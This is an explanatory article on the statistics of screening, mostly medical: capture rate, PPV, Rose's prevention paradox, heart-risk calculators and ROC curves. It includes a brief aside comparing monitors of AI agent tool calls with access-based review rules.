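# Screening for high-risk cases when most harms come from ordinary ones

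## What screening does and how it is scored

Screening is a quick, rough check of many cases to find the few that should get a slower, better one. Most of the theory comes from medicine, where health services test people who feel well for diseases they may have without knowing it. Wilson and Jungner set out the principles in a 1968 publication for the World Health Organization (WHO), and they treated a positive result only as a reason to send someone to a doctor for diagnosis. WHO's *Screening programmes* (2020), a guide for policy-makers, compares screening to a sieve that separates people who probably have the condition from those who probably do not. Screening misses some people who have the condition and flags some who do not.

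Most of the cases that screening examines are harmless. The UK National Screening Committee's *What evidence supports the UK NSC to recommend screening* (2026) notes that most people offered a test will never develop the condition. The WHO guide warns that a programme can therefore expose more people to its harms than it can help. These harms include needless investigations, anxiety, and treatment for something that would never have hurt them.

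Screening works the same way wherever people look for something rare among many cases, whether the cases are patients, airline passengers, bank payments or conversations with a chatbot. A harmful case already contains the harm or later leads to it. A risk feature is an observable property that makes harm more likely without showing that it is present. A screen flags the cases that have a chosen risk feature and leaves alone the rest, which are called ordinary cases.

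### A table of counts

In this example, 1,000 of one million cases are harmful. One case in twenty has a risk feature, and a case with the feature is ten times as likely to be harmful as a case without it. The screen flags exactly the cases with the feature, so it flags 50,000 and leaves 950,000 ordinary cases.

These numbers already settle where the harms are. Write r for the risk of an ordinary case. The ordinary cases then hold 950,000 × r harms. The flagged cases, at ten times the risk, hold 50,000 × 10r, which is 500,000 × r. Together that makes 1,450,000 × r, and it has to equal 1,000. So r is about 0.069%, or one in 1,450, and the risk of a flagged case is about 0.69%, or one in 145. Multiplying back gives about 345 harms among the flagged cases and 655 among the ordinary ones. Put differently, 50,000 flagged cases produce as much harm as 500,000 ordinary cases would, and there are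 950,000 ordinary cases. (The same steps give a general formula for any flag rate and any relative risk.)

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 345 | 49,655 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary | 655 | 949,345 | 950,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Statisticians call this a two-by-two table, and computer scientists call it a confusion matrix. Every measure of a screen is one number in the table divided by another, or a ratio of two such fractions.

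| Measure | Calculation | Value here | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | harmful cases ÷ all cases | 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1% | prevalence |
| Flag rate | flagged cases ÷ all cases | 50,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 5% | |
| Capture rate | flagged harmful cases ÷ all harmful cases | 345 ÷ 1,000 = 34.5% | sensitivity, detection rate, recall |
| False positive rate | flagged harmless cases ÷ all harmless cases | 49,655 ÷ 999,000 = 5.0% | 100% minus specificity |
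| Positive predictive value (PPV) | flagged harmful cases ÷ all flagged cases | 345 ÷ 50,000 = 0.7% | precision |
| Relative risk | risk of flagged cases ÷ risk of ordinary cases | 0.69% ÷ 0.069% = 10 | risk ratio |

The false positive rate is close to the flag rate because nearly all the cases are harmless. The two rates are normally this close when the harm is rare.

Relative risk differs from the other measures in the list because it describes the feature without showing how many cases carry it. *Measures of Risk*, a course text from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), illustrates it with a 1999 outbreak of tuberculosis in a South Carolina prison. The disease developed in 28 of 157 inmates in the east wing of the dormitory and 4 of 137 in the west wing. The risks are 17.8% and 2.9%, which gives a relative risk of about six. That is lower than the relative risk of ten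 in the example above, but the east wing still had 28 of the 32 patients, or 88%, partly because more than half of the inmates lived there. A feature that only 5% of cases carry would need a far higher relative risk to account for a similar share of the harm.

### How many flags are harmful, and how many harms carry a flag

Someone deciding what to do with a flagged case needs the PPV, while someone responsible for the total amount of harm needs the capture rate. People probably confuse the two because they share a numerator, the 345 flagged harmful cases. The PPV divides that number by all flagged cases, and the capture rate divides it by all harmful cases.

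The example does badly on both counts. Reviewers will go through about 144 harmless flagged cases for each harmful one. Even if they prevent every harm among the flagged cases, 655 of the 1,000 harms will still happen. The absence of a flag also offers little reassurance, since it lowers a case's risk only from the average of 0.1% to 0.069%.

These results occur even though the feature is useful. The flagged group contains 345 harms, almost seven times the roughly 50 expected in a random draw of 50,000 cases.

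Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, traces the mix-up to a fallacy logicians call confusion of the inverse. Most dogs have four legs, but that does not mean most four-legged animals are dogs. In the same way, a screen can flag nearly every harmful case while nearly every flag is false. Among the published results Trevethan collects, one test for a cause of shoulder pain had a capture rate of 96%, but it also flagged 93% of the patients who did not have the condition, and its PPV was 15%. A test for peripheral artery disease had a PPV of 100% but missed more than half of the patients who had the disease. Neither the capture rate nor the PPV can be worked out from the other, so readers of a report on a screen need both.

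Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the screen sorts correctly, does not supply the missing information. Stewart and Connors (2004), in *Screening for Alcohol Problems*, point out that for an uncommon disorder accuracy is almost the same number as specificity, the share of harmless cases that the screen leaves alone. The screen in the example is 95% accurate, while a screen that caught nobody because it flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate.

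The term "false positive rate" can refer to two different figures. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, imagines a test for mild cognitive impairment given to 10,000 people, of whom 100 have it. The test finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 others, so 5% of the healthy people get a false alarm, while 86% of the alarms are false. "False positive rate" usually means the 5%. Colquhoun calls the 86% the false discovery rate, but he allows "false positive rate" as another name for that kind of figure. In the example of the million cases, the two figures are 5% and 99.3%. When a vendor or a newspaper quotes a false positive rate, it is worth asking whether the denominator was everyone without the condition or everyone flagged.

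### Thresholds, classifiers and where the counts come from

Some features are either present or absent. Others are measured as a number, so someone has to choose a threshold, the value at which the screen starts to flag cases. The Alcohol Use Disorders Identification Test, which has ten questions, gives a score from 0 to 40, and doctors usually take a score of 8 or more as a sign of hazardous drinking. Stewart and Connors explain that a threshold of 4 would pick up more people with a drinking problem, but also more people without one. A threshold of 10 would pick up fewer of both.

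A classifier works the same way. It is a program, usually trained on labelled examples, that assigns each case to a class such as "harmful" or "harmless", often by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold.

How much a threshold can move the results is visible in Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, who take their counts from a study of 2,162 men. All of the men had a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, and all had a biopsy, so the true answer was available for each of them. The test under study was PSA density, the level of the protein divided by the volume of the prostate. At a threshold of 0.08 it flagged 1,889 men:

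| | Significant cancer | No significant cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 489 | 1,400 | 1,889 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 263 | 273 |
| Total | 499 | 1,663 | 2,162 |

The capture rate is 98% and the false positive rate is 84%. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 increases them to 99.6% and 97%, while raising it to 0.15 reduces them to 72% and 43%. Moving the threshold can't improve both rates; that takes a better test. The right threshold depends on which mistake is worse, a missed cancer or a needless biopsy.

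The PPV at 0.08 is 26%, which looks splendid next to the 0.7% of the example. But 23% of these men had a significant cancer to begin with, so the flag raised the probability by three percentage points. A PPV means little without the base rate beside it. (Bayes' theorem is the rule that connects them.)

This matters most when researchers assemble the group themselves. *Biostatistics*, an article on reading two-by-two tables, discusses an old trial of a blood-sugar test on 70 diabetic patients and 510 people who were presumably healthy. The test was positive in 56 of the diabetics, a capture rate of 80%, and in 49 of the others, a false positive rate of 9.6%. Of the 105 positive results, 56 (53%) were correct, but that share can't be used as the test's PPV because the researchers chose the proportion of diabetics. If they had recruited 5,100 healthy people instead of 510, the same test would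 have given about 490 false positives, and the "PPV" would have been near 10%. Similarly, testing a classifier on a collection of known harmful and harmless examples can give its capture rate and false positive rate, but its PPV in use has to come from the population in which it will run.

### Harm already present and harm still to come

Some screens look for a harm that exists at the moment of the check, such as a tumour or malicious code in a file. Others use a feature, such as age or blood pressure, to predict a harm that has not happened yet. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a standard for reporting medical prediction models, distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate the probability that a condition is present, from prognostic models, which estimate whether an outcome will occur. The two-by-two table can be used to score either kind of screen, but its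 numbers mean slightly different things for each.

A measure of future harm needs a time limit. We can ask how many people have heart disease today, but to ask how many will have a heart attack, we need to specify a period, such as ten years. Epidemiologists use separate terms for these measures. CDC's *Lesson 3* distinguishes prevalence, the share of people who have a condition, from the incidence proportion, the share who develop it over a period. *Screening for Future Cardiovascular Disease Using Age Alone* (Wald, Simmonds and Morris, 2011) defines the capture rate as the share of people with a first heart attack or stroke in a set period whom the screen had flagged. The screen in that study flagged everyone aged 55 or over. In a simulated population of 500,000, modelled on England and Wales, it captured 86% of first events with a false positive rate of 24%.

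That 24% depends on which ages are included. Wald and his co-authors included everyone from birth to 89. When they left out people under 40, the same screen's false positive rates roughly doubled at the same capture rates, because this removed about half of the unaffected people, almost none of whom the screen had flagged, from the denominator.

False alarms also differ between detecting a disease and predicting one. If a scan shows a shadow and the biopsy finds no cancer, the scan was wrong, and a better scan might have been right. If a man is flagged because he is 60 and then goes ten years without a heart attack, his age was still correct, and no further test on the day he was flagged could have shown he was a false positive. One can look for additional predictors or wait.

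Waiting to see who falls ill can also mislead, because people act on being flagged. If a flagged man takes preventive drugs and stays well, we can't tell whether the drugs helped or he was never going to fall ill. Wald and colleagues avoided this problem by counting the events that would occur without treatment, which is easy in a simulation but not in a working clinic. Timing also matters for the unflagged group. The UK government's guide *NHS screening explained* notes that people with a low-chance result can still develop the condition later.

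The two kinds are often used one after the other. The UK National Screening Committee's *Updated definition of targeted screening will help clarify remit* (2022) distinguishes population screening, for large groups at generally low risk, from targeted screening, for groups at above-average risk. In a targeted programme, a risk feature decides who gets the test, and the test then looks for the disease. However good the test is, it cannot find harms in cases the feature doesn't flag. In the million cases above, a flawless test run only on the flagged 50,000 would find all 345 harms among them and none of the other 655.

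Screens for AI systems also come in both kinds. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, taking actions with little human direction, although OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* notes that the understanding of what qualifies is still evolving. A tool call is a single request by an agent to another program, for instance to run code or send an email. A monitor that checks each tool call for a command to delete a company's records looks for the harm itself. A rule that sends every agent with access to those records to a human reviewer relies on a risk feature, the access, which may never lead to harm.

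## Why most harms can come from low-risk cases

In the example of the million cases, 655 of the 1,000 harms still occur among the ordinary cases, even though the feature multiplies risk by ten. The split depends only on the size of the flagged group and its relative risk.

### A formula for the flagged share

Let h be the flag rate, R the relative risk and r the risk of an ordinary case. In a population of N cases, the flagged group has hN cases at risk Rr, so it produces hN × Rr harms. The ordinary group has (1 − h)N cases at risk r, so it produces (1 − h)N × r. Dividing the flagged harms by all harms makes N and r cancel:

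share of harms in the flagged group = hR / (hR + 1 − h)

In the example, hR is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the capture rate is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95) = 34.5%, the same as the rate calculated from counts. Because r cancels out, the base rate does not affect the capture rate. A feature with the same h and R would capture 34.5% of the harms whether there were 1,000 or 50,000.

The flagged group accounts for most of the harms only if hR exceeds 1 − h, or equivalently, if R exceeds (1 − h)/h. The table's last column gives this break-even value, and the other columns give the share of harms that the screen captures.

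| Flag rate | R = 2 | R = 5 | R = 10 | R = 20 | R = 100 | Break-even R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 16.8% | 50.3% | 99 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 51.3% | 84.0% | 19 |
| 20% | 33.3% | 55.6% | 71.4% | 83.3% | 96.2% | 4 |

Relative risks of 20 or more are unusual for the features that doctors screen for. Khoury and Wagener's *Epidemiologic Evaluation of the Use of Genetics to Improve the Predictive Value* gives 2 or 3 as ordinary figures for the common chronic diseases. With a relative risk of 3, the flagged group would have to include more than a quarter of the population to contain most of the cases.

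Khoury, Newill and Chase (1985), in *Epidemiologic evaluation of screening for risk factors*, worked out how relative risk, the frequency of a risk factor and the frequency of the disease together determine a screen's capture rate and PPV. They focused on genetic markers but noted that the approach also suits other risk factors. How common the marker is relative to the disease limits both measures. If a screen flags 50,000 cases and only 1,000 harms exist, its PPV cannot exceed 2%, however high the relative risk. If it flags 100 cases, it can capture at most 10% of the 1,000 harms, even if every flag is correct.

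When the marker and the disease are equally common, neither limit applies, but Khoury and colleagues found that predicting a rare disease still requires relative risks above 100. In the million cases, a feature that is present in 1,000 cases and multiplies risk by 100 would capture about 9% of the harms, and about 9% of its flags would be correct. Raising both figures to 50% would require a relative risk of 999.

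Khoury and Wagener give the matching formula for PPV, which in the symbols used here is the base rate times R, divided by 1 + h(R − 1). They apply it to a disease that 1% of people get in their lifetime and a factor that doubles the risk and is present in 10% of people. The PPV is 1.8%, and by the share formula, 18% of the cases are among people with the factor.

They then suppose that the factor harms only people with a certain genotype, which 1% of the population carries. Flagging people who have both the factor and the genotype raises the PPV to 91.8%. But only one person in 1,000 has both, so this group accounts for about 9% of all cases.

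The opposite happens with a very common marker, which can identify most cases but only by flagging most people. Khoury and Wagener discuss a gene variant that one research group had linked to a sevenfold risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. About two-thirds of the population may carry it. On those numbers, carriers would account for 93% of cases. But preeclampsia occurs in at most 5% of pregnancies, so no more than about 7% of carriers would develop it.

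The capture rate also overstates how much harm a feature causes. At ordinary risk, the 50,000 flagged cases in the example would still have produced about 34 harms, so the feature can account for only 310 of their 345. Those 310 are 31% of all 1,000 harms, a share epidemiologists call the population attributable fraction. Completely cancelling the feature's effect would still leave 690 harms.

### Geoffrey Rose and the age of mothers

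Geoffrey Rose, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, came to the same point in *Strategy of prevention* (Rose, 1981), which drew lessons from cardiovascular disease. One of those lessons, which he called the "prevention paradox", concerns how little a preventive measure offers each person. In a 1984 lecture to epidemiologists in Vancouver, published the next year, he used figures on Down's syndrome to argue that most harms can come from low-risk cases.

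The chance that a baby has Down's syndrome rises steeply with the mother's age. In Rose's figures, it was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and 34.6 per 1,000 for mothers of 45 and over. But mothers under 30 had 78% of all births, and they had 51% of the babies with Down's syndrome, while mothers of 40 and over had 13%. Rose concluded that many people at small risk may produce more cases than a few people at high risk, and he thought this was common.

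We can also use his figures to try different cut-offs. Each row below compares mothers of a given age or older, who count as flagged, with all younger mothers. The last two columns come from the share formula.

| Flag mothers aged | Share of births flagged | Share of Down's syndrome births captured | Relative risk | Break-even R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 and over | 0.05% | 2% | about 41 | 1,999 |
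| 40 and over | 1% | 13% | about 15 | 99 |
| 35 and over | 6% | 29% | about 6.4 | 16 |
| 30 and over | 22% | 49% | about 3.4 | 3.5 |

Lowering the age cutoff adds mothers at lower risk, so the flagged group's relative risk falls. The break-even value falls faster because the group is growing. Even so, flagging every mother aged 30 or over covers just under half of the cases.

These percentages describe one population at one time. Suppose that women had children later, so that 50% of births were to mothers under 30, 30% to those aged 30 to 34, 15% to those aged 35 to 39, 4.5% to those aged 40 to 44 and 0.5% to those aged 45 and over. With the same risk at each age, mothers aged 35 and over would have about 64% of the babies with Down's syndrome instead of 29%. Anyone who uses a capture rate from another country or decade is therefore also assuming the same mix of cases.

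For heart disease, Rose used data from a British prevention project that had followed middle-aged men for five years. The 15% of men with the worst risk factors had 32% of the heart attacks. By the formula, their relative risk was about 2.7, but a group that size would need a relative risk of about 5.7 to have most of the heart attacks. Adding signs of existing heart disease improved the prediction, and 22% of men with both the signs and the risk factors had a heart attack. But these men were only 2% of the total and had 12% of the heart attacks.

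Coronary heart disease was so common that it was the leading cause of death even for men in the lowest risk group. Rose, who had been pleased with his own low coronary risk, found this out when he wondered which other disease was most likely to kill a man like him.

### Graded risk and the choice of cut-off

Risk rises gradually with age, blood pressure and cholesterol, so these measures do not divide people into two groups. The number of harms at each level of risk equals the number of cases at that level times their risk. A level's share of the total is its harms divided by the sum of harms over all levels. The formula for flagged and ordinary cases is the same calculation with two levels.

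When each risk level contains the same number of people, its share of the harm depends only on its risk. Primary Care Notebook's *mrfit study* summarises a large American study that divided men aged 35 to 57 into fifths by cholesterol. If the coronary death rate in the lowest fifth is 1, the rates in the other four are 1.29, 1.73, 2.21 and 3.42. The five rates add up to 9.65, so the top fifth had about 35% of the deaths and the other four-fifths had 65%.

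The share formula needs the risk in the top fifth relative to everyone outside it, but 3.42 compares the top fifth with only the bottom fifth. The average rate outside the top fifth is 1.56 times the rate in the bottom fifth, so the relevant relative risk is 3.42 / 1.56, or about 2.2. Researchers often publish the comparison between the extremes because it shows the gradient well, but it makes a screen look more powerful than it is.

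The top fifth accounts for a larger share of the deaths that lower cholesterol might have prevented than of all deaths. If excess deaths are those above the number each fifth would have had at the lowest fifth's death rate, about 52% of them were in the top fifth. Preventable harm can therefore be distributed differently from total harm, although almost half of the excess deaths here were still among men below the top fifth.

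A recent cohort is large enough to show the effect of changing the cut-off. Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, studied 193,885 members of a Southern California health plan who were between 40 and 75 in 2013 and had no diabetes, known cardiovascular disease or recent prescription for statins, which lower cholesterol. They used PREVENT, a set of equations that the American Heart Association introduced in 2023, to calculate each person's ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from coronary disease. Over ten years, 6,528 people had a first event.

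The researchers wanted to know how accurate the predictions were, but their counts also show where the events occurred:

| Flag people with an estimated risk of at least | Share of people flagged | Share of events captured | Relative risk | Break-even R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7% | 16% | 3.9 | 20 |
| 7.5% | 12% | 34% | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| 5% | 27% | 57% | 3.6 | 2.7 |

With a cut-off of 7.5%, two-thirds of the events happened to people whom the equations would not have flagged. When the cut-off was lowered to 5%, the relative risk hardly changed, but the flagged group more than doubled in size and so included most of the events.

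Statin use may have affected these numbers. Nearly half of the cohort filled at least one statin prescription during the ten years, and people with high risk estimates did so more often. If the drugs prevented events mainly in the flagged group, the table understates the share of events that group would have had without them. Applying the event rates of people who never took statins to everyone in the same risk band lowers the share of events below the 7.5% cut-off from 66% to about 60%. This correction is rough, since people who stay off statins also differ in other ways from those who take them.

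The choice of equation can matter as much as the choice of cut-off. Lee and colleagues also scored the same people with the Pooled Cohort Equations, an older calculator that gives most people higher estimates. At the same cut-off of 7.5%, it flagged about 29% of the cohort, and the flagged group had 60% of the events. The older calculator captured more events because it flagged more people. The two calculators were almost equally good at ranking people by risk. If we pick one person who had an event and one who did not, either calculator gives the first person the higher score about 72% of the time.

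In a different population, most harms can come from high-risk cases instead. Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, applied a new American guideline to 6,098 people who had joined a heart study between 2000 and 2002. The guideline recommends statins when the risk estimated by PREVENT is at least 5%. Of the 366 people who had an event over about ten years, only 66 (18%) had been below that cut-off. The relative risk was about 4.5, not much higher than in the Californian cohort. But this group was older, with ages up to 84, and about a quarter had diabetes, so the cut-off flagged 50% of them instead of 27%. When half of a population is flagged, any relative risk above one means that most events occur in the flagged group.

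Chiolero, Paradis and Paccaud (2015), in *The pseudo-high-risk prevention strategy*, argue that lowering the cut-off is a poor way to deal with missed harms. They note that an earlier American guideline had already made 49% of adults between 45 and 75 eligible for statins. For many risk factors, the same improvement in the risk factor prevents fewer cases among people at middling risk than among the same number of people at high risk, while the side effects of treatment stay much the same. A lower cut-off therefore captures more harms, but flagging each additional person brings less benefit. In their view, Rose's observation was not an argument for giving individual treatment to ever larger groups.

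They have a good case where treatment is costly or has serious side effects, but a weaker one where it is cheap and safe. Even Chiolero and co-authors make an exception for a proposal to give everyone over 55 a combined pill without assessing their individual risk.

### First heart attacks below the treatment threshold

Another way to measure the pattern is to start with people who have had a heart attack and check whether a screen would have flagged them. Researchers at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York did this with patients under 66 who had no known coronary disease and came in with a first heart attack between January 2020 and July 2025. They calculated the risk score each patient would have received two days earlier.

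According to Mount Sinai's November 2025 announcement of the results, *Current Heart Attack Screening Tools Are Not Optimal*, 209 of 465 patients (45%) would have scored below 7.5% on the standard calculator, and guidelines would not have recommended preventive treatment or further tests for them. With PREVENT, the number rose to 285 (61%). These shares are close to the 40% and 66% of events below the same cut-off in the Californian cohort, although that cohort was older and its events included strokes.

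A calculator can estimate everyone's risk correctly and still leave many heart attacks below the threshold. In the Californian cohort, PREVENT gave people in the lowest band an average risk of 2.3%, and 2.0% of them had an event. The equations did not underestimate that group's risk, but the group still had 43% of the events because it contained 73% of the people. The announcement therefore overstates the result by treating it as a major flaw in the tools.

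The study includes no healthy people, so it gives a capture rate but no relative risk or positive predictive value. Its age limit raises the share of cases missed, because older people have higher scores and would more often have been above the threshold.

The researchers suggest scanning arteries for plaque instead of relying on scores and symptoms. That could help, because a scan looks for disease that is already there. But to judge it, we would need to know how many people the scans would flag and how many of those would go on to have a heart attack. A group of only heart-attack patients cannot provide either number.

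A broader flag would capture most first heart attacks. *First myocardial infarction*, a much larger study by Nurmohamed, Ngo-Metzger and colleagues, examined the records of 4,657,412 American patients who had a first heart attack between 2017 and 2022. Only 18% had no standard risk factor, such as high blood pressure, on record, so a rule that flagged anyone with at least one recorded risk factor would have captured the other 82%. It would also have flagged many people who never had a heart attack, since high blood pressure alone affected 32% of people in the Californian cohort.

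Even the 18% may include people with unrecorded risk factors, since 22% of the patients had no documented visit to a doctor beforehand. Patients with recorded risk factors were not always treated either. Nurmohamed and colleagues found that 63% of all the patients had not been prescribed any preventive drug. These health services were probably preventing far fewer heart attacks than they could have with the flag.

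### When the flagged cases hold most of the harm

A small group can account for most harms if its relative risk is high enough. The clearest example in this literature is people who already have cardiovascular disease, whom both the Californian and the New York researchers left out because they were studying first events. In a sample of 39,277 American adults described in *Risk–Treatment Discordance and Fatal Cardiovascular Disease*, 61.5% of fatal cardiovascular events happened to people who already had a diagnosis when the study began. Someone who could pick only one group in which to prevent deaths would find more of them in this one, although the remaining 38.5% is still a large share.

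Harm can be far more concentrated when one source can cause many events. A person can have only one first heart attack, so a flagged group's risk can never exceed 100%. If one ordinary case in five is harmful, no feature can have a relative risk above five. Rates of repeated events have no such ceiling. Suppose ten sources out of a million cause 60 incidents each, while all the others together cause 400. A screen that flagged only those ten sources, or 0.001% of the total, would catch 60% of the incidents.

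Analysts therefore need to decide what to count before applying the formula. Those ten sources would look insignificant in a count of sources that ever caused an incident, but would dominate a count of incidents. Such a screen also works only if past high rates continue. If the ten worst sources of one year were merely the unluckiest, ten others may replace them the next year.

Differences in severity can also reverse the result. The calculations so far count every harm equally, just as Lee and colleagues counted a survivable heart attack and a fatal stroke as one event each. If the average flagged harm is S times as severe as the average ordinary harm, the flagged share of total harm becomes hRS / (hRS + 1 − h). In the example of a million cases, if each flagged harm is ten times as severe as an ordinary one, the 345 flagged harms count as much as 3,450 ordinary harms. Only 655 harms occurred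 among ordinary cases, so the flagged group accounts for 84% of the total harm.

The two groups do equal damage when flagged harms are on average 1.9 times as severe as unflagged ones, because 655 divided by 345 is 1.9. A screen that misses most harms may therefore catch most of the damage, provided that its feature predicts severe harms and not just frequent ones. But if the feature mainly picks out minor harms, which may be easier to notice in advance, the flagged group's share of the damage will be smaller than its 34.5% share of the count.

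Sometimes the weights come from a natural unit, such as money lost or years of life. When harms differ in kind, someone has to decide how many minor injuries equal one death, and that decision can determine which group looks more important. In the example, raising the factor from 1.5 to 3 raises the flagged cases' share of the total harm from 44% to 61%.

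## Why a strong risk factor can be a poor screening test

High cholesterol is a well-established risk factor for heart disease, but a screen that measured only cholesterol would miss most of the people who later have a heart attack. In *When can a risk factor be used as a worthwhile screening test?*, Wald, Hackshaw and Frost (1999) used cholesterol as an example of a common misunderstanding. Researchers usually study risk factors to learn what causes a disease, and then someone proposes the same factors as screening tests. Wald and colleagues thought few people realised how strongly a factor must be associated with a disease to be useful for screening.

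To show that a factor matters, researchers only need to find that its average differs between people who fall ill and people who don't. Suppose each of the million cases in the running example has a score, and the 1,000 harmful cases score half a standard deviation (SD) higher on average than the harmless ones. The SD measures how widely values spread around their average. With 1,000 harmful cases, chance would typically shift their average by only about 0.03 SD. The observed difference is 16 times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet a threshold that flags 5% of the harmless cases would catch only 13% of the harmful ones. If the difference were 0.1 SD, it would still be about three times what chance typically produces, but the same threshold would catch only 6% of the harmful cases, compared with 5% if cases were flagged at random.

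### Two overlapping curves

These capture rates come from a simple model. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Both curves have the same spread, and their averages lie d standard deviations apart. If the harmless cases have an average of 0 and an SD of 1, then 5% of them score above 1.645, so a threshold there gives a false positive rate of 5%. The harmful cases have an average of d, and the share of them above the threshold is

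capture rate = Φ(d − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d = 1, the threshold is still 0.645 SD above the average harmful case, and only 26% of harmful cases exceed it.

| Separation d | Odds ratio, top fifth against bottom fifth | Capture rate at 5% false positives | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 17 | 26% | 0.76 |
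| 2 | 390 | 64% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 16,000 | 91% | 0.98 |

The odds in a group are its harmful cases divided by its harmless ones. The second column gives the odds ratio, which is the odds in the top fifth of scores divided by the odds in the bottom fifth. A risk factor with an odds ratio of 17 would be unusually strong, but as a screen it would miss three-quarters of the cases. In *How physiology solves the gene‐centric impasse*, Noble and Bourret (2026) quote a more extreme example from the 1999 paper, in which even an odds ratio of 200 gives a capture rate of no more than about 56%. The capture rate can be this low because the odds ratio compares the two ends of the distribution, and most people are in between.

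Cholesterol is much weaker than that. In the large American study of middle-aged men described earlier, the coronary death rate in the top fifth was 3.42 times the rate in the bottom fifth. The model reproduces this ratio with d at about 0.44, which means the two curves share more than 80% of their area. It then predicts that 34% of the deaths would occur in the top fifth, close to the 35% calculated from the study's rates. At a false positive rate of 5%, the model gives a capture rate of 11%. *The efficacy of combining several risk factors as a screening test* (Wald, Morris and Rish, 2005) puts the figure at about 15% each for cholesterol and blood pressure. On either estimate, at least 85% of the people who fall ill would have tested negative.

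Some factors don't fit the model. If a minority of the affected people have extremely high values while the rest have normal ones, a high threshold can identify that minority with few false alarms, but it still misses the other affected people.

### The area under the ROC curve

A false positive rate of 5% is only one choice. Plotting the capture rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Researchers often summarise a test by the area under this curve (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect test and 0.5 for a test that ranks cases at random.

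The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. In the model, the difference between the two scores has a mean of d and an SD of √2, so the AUC is Φ(d/√2).

The two heart-risk calculators in the Californian cohort ranked such pairs correctly about 72% of the time, so their AUC was about 0.72, which corresponds to a d of 0.82. At the false positive rates that the three PREVENT cut-offs produced, the model predicts capture rates of 19%, 35% and 57%. The actual rates were 16%, 34% and 57%. Two bell curves therefore describe a real calculator with many inputs fairly well, though they slightly overstate its capture rate at the highest cut-off.

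In the model, an AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a capture rate of only 26% at a 5% false positive rate, although the AUC itself may look respectable. Hingorani (2025), in *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores*, regards a capture rate of 80% at that false positive rate as good and 15% as poor. Reaching 80% requires a separation of 2.5 SD, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.96 and an odds ratio of 2,284 between the top and bottom fifths.

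In their 2011 simulation of screening by age, Wald and colleagues object that the AUC doesn't show how well a test performs at any particular false positive rate. It averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Their results also show that the AUC depends on who is in the population. Screening by age alone had an AUC of 0.89 among people from birth to 89 and only 0.79 among those aged 40 to 89. The AUC is higher in the wider group because it also reflects how well age separates children from pensioners, which doctors don't need a screening test to do.

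### Combining several factors

Several factors together separate the groups better than one does, but the gain is smaller than one might expect. Suppose k independent factors each separate the two groups by d standard deviations. Adding up each person's k scores multiplies the gap between the group averages by k, but it also multiplies the spread by √k. The combined separation is therefore d√k, so doubling it takes four times as many factors.

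Wald and colleagues calculated the results of combining risk factors that each detect 15% of cases at a 5% false-positive rate, about as well as cholesterol does. Three such factors together detect 28% of cases, and five detect 39%. The researchers estimated that detecting about 80% would take 15 or 20 factors, and the formula gives 17. If each factor detects only 10% of cases on its own, 15 together detect 41%, and the formula gives about 47 factors for 80%. The researchers concluded that combining factors to screen for heart disease was impractical because too few were known and their associations with the disease were too weak.

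Their calculation assumes that the factors are independent, and this matters a great deal. If every pair of factors had a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the combined separation could never exceed d/√0.2, however many factors we added. For factors that capture 15% each, the limit would be a capture rate of about 39%, no better than five independent factors. (Heart risk factors are not that entangled. The 2011 simulation treated the correlations between them as zero, since they are low among people of the same age and sex.)

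### Age compared with a full risk assessment

Combining risk factors can also add little because one factor already provides most of the predictive power, as age does for heart attacks and strokes. Wald and colleagues compared screening by age alone with screening by the Framingham equations, a standard calculator that combines age with sex, smoking, diabetes, blood pressure and cholesterol.

The age-55 cut-off captured 86% of cases with a false positive rate of 24%, compared with 21% for the full assessment repeated every five years. At a 65% capture rate, age alone flagged 12% of unaffected people, compared with 9% for five-yearly assessment and 7% for yearly assessment. Assuming that an assessment costs £150 and treatment costs £200 a year, the researchers estimated the cost per year of life gained without cardiovascular disease at about £2,000 for age screening and £2,200 for five-yearly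 assessment. They argued that age screening deserved consideration because it needs no blood tests or medical examinations.

Age alone and regular risk assessment differ more in performance when we exclude people whom neither would flag. Over the whole age range, the AUC was between 0.89 and 0.91 for age alone, five-yearly assessment and annual assessment. Among people aged 40 to 89, it was 0.79 for age alone, 0.83 for five-yearly assessment and 0.86 for annual assessment. For a doctor seeing middle-aged patients, blood pressure and cholesterol therefore add more than the comparison across all ages suggests.

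Age screening also misses events in younger people, who lose more healthy years to them. The cut-off of 55 therefore captured only 72% of the healthy years lost to first events. The full assessment has much the same weakness. With a cut-off of 20% ten-year risk, it missed 5% of the people over 70 who had an event, but 52% of those in their fifties.

### The dispute over polygenic scores

Genetics seemed to offer the independent risk factors that were missing. A polygenic risk score adds up many DNA variants, from a few hundred to a few million, and weights each by how strongly it is associated with a disease. One sample of blood or saliva can provide scores for many diseases, and because inherited DNA does not change, the sample could be taken at birth, decades before blood pressure or cholesterol becomes informative.

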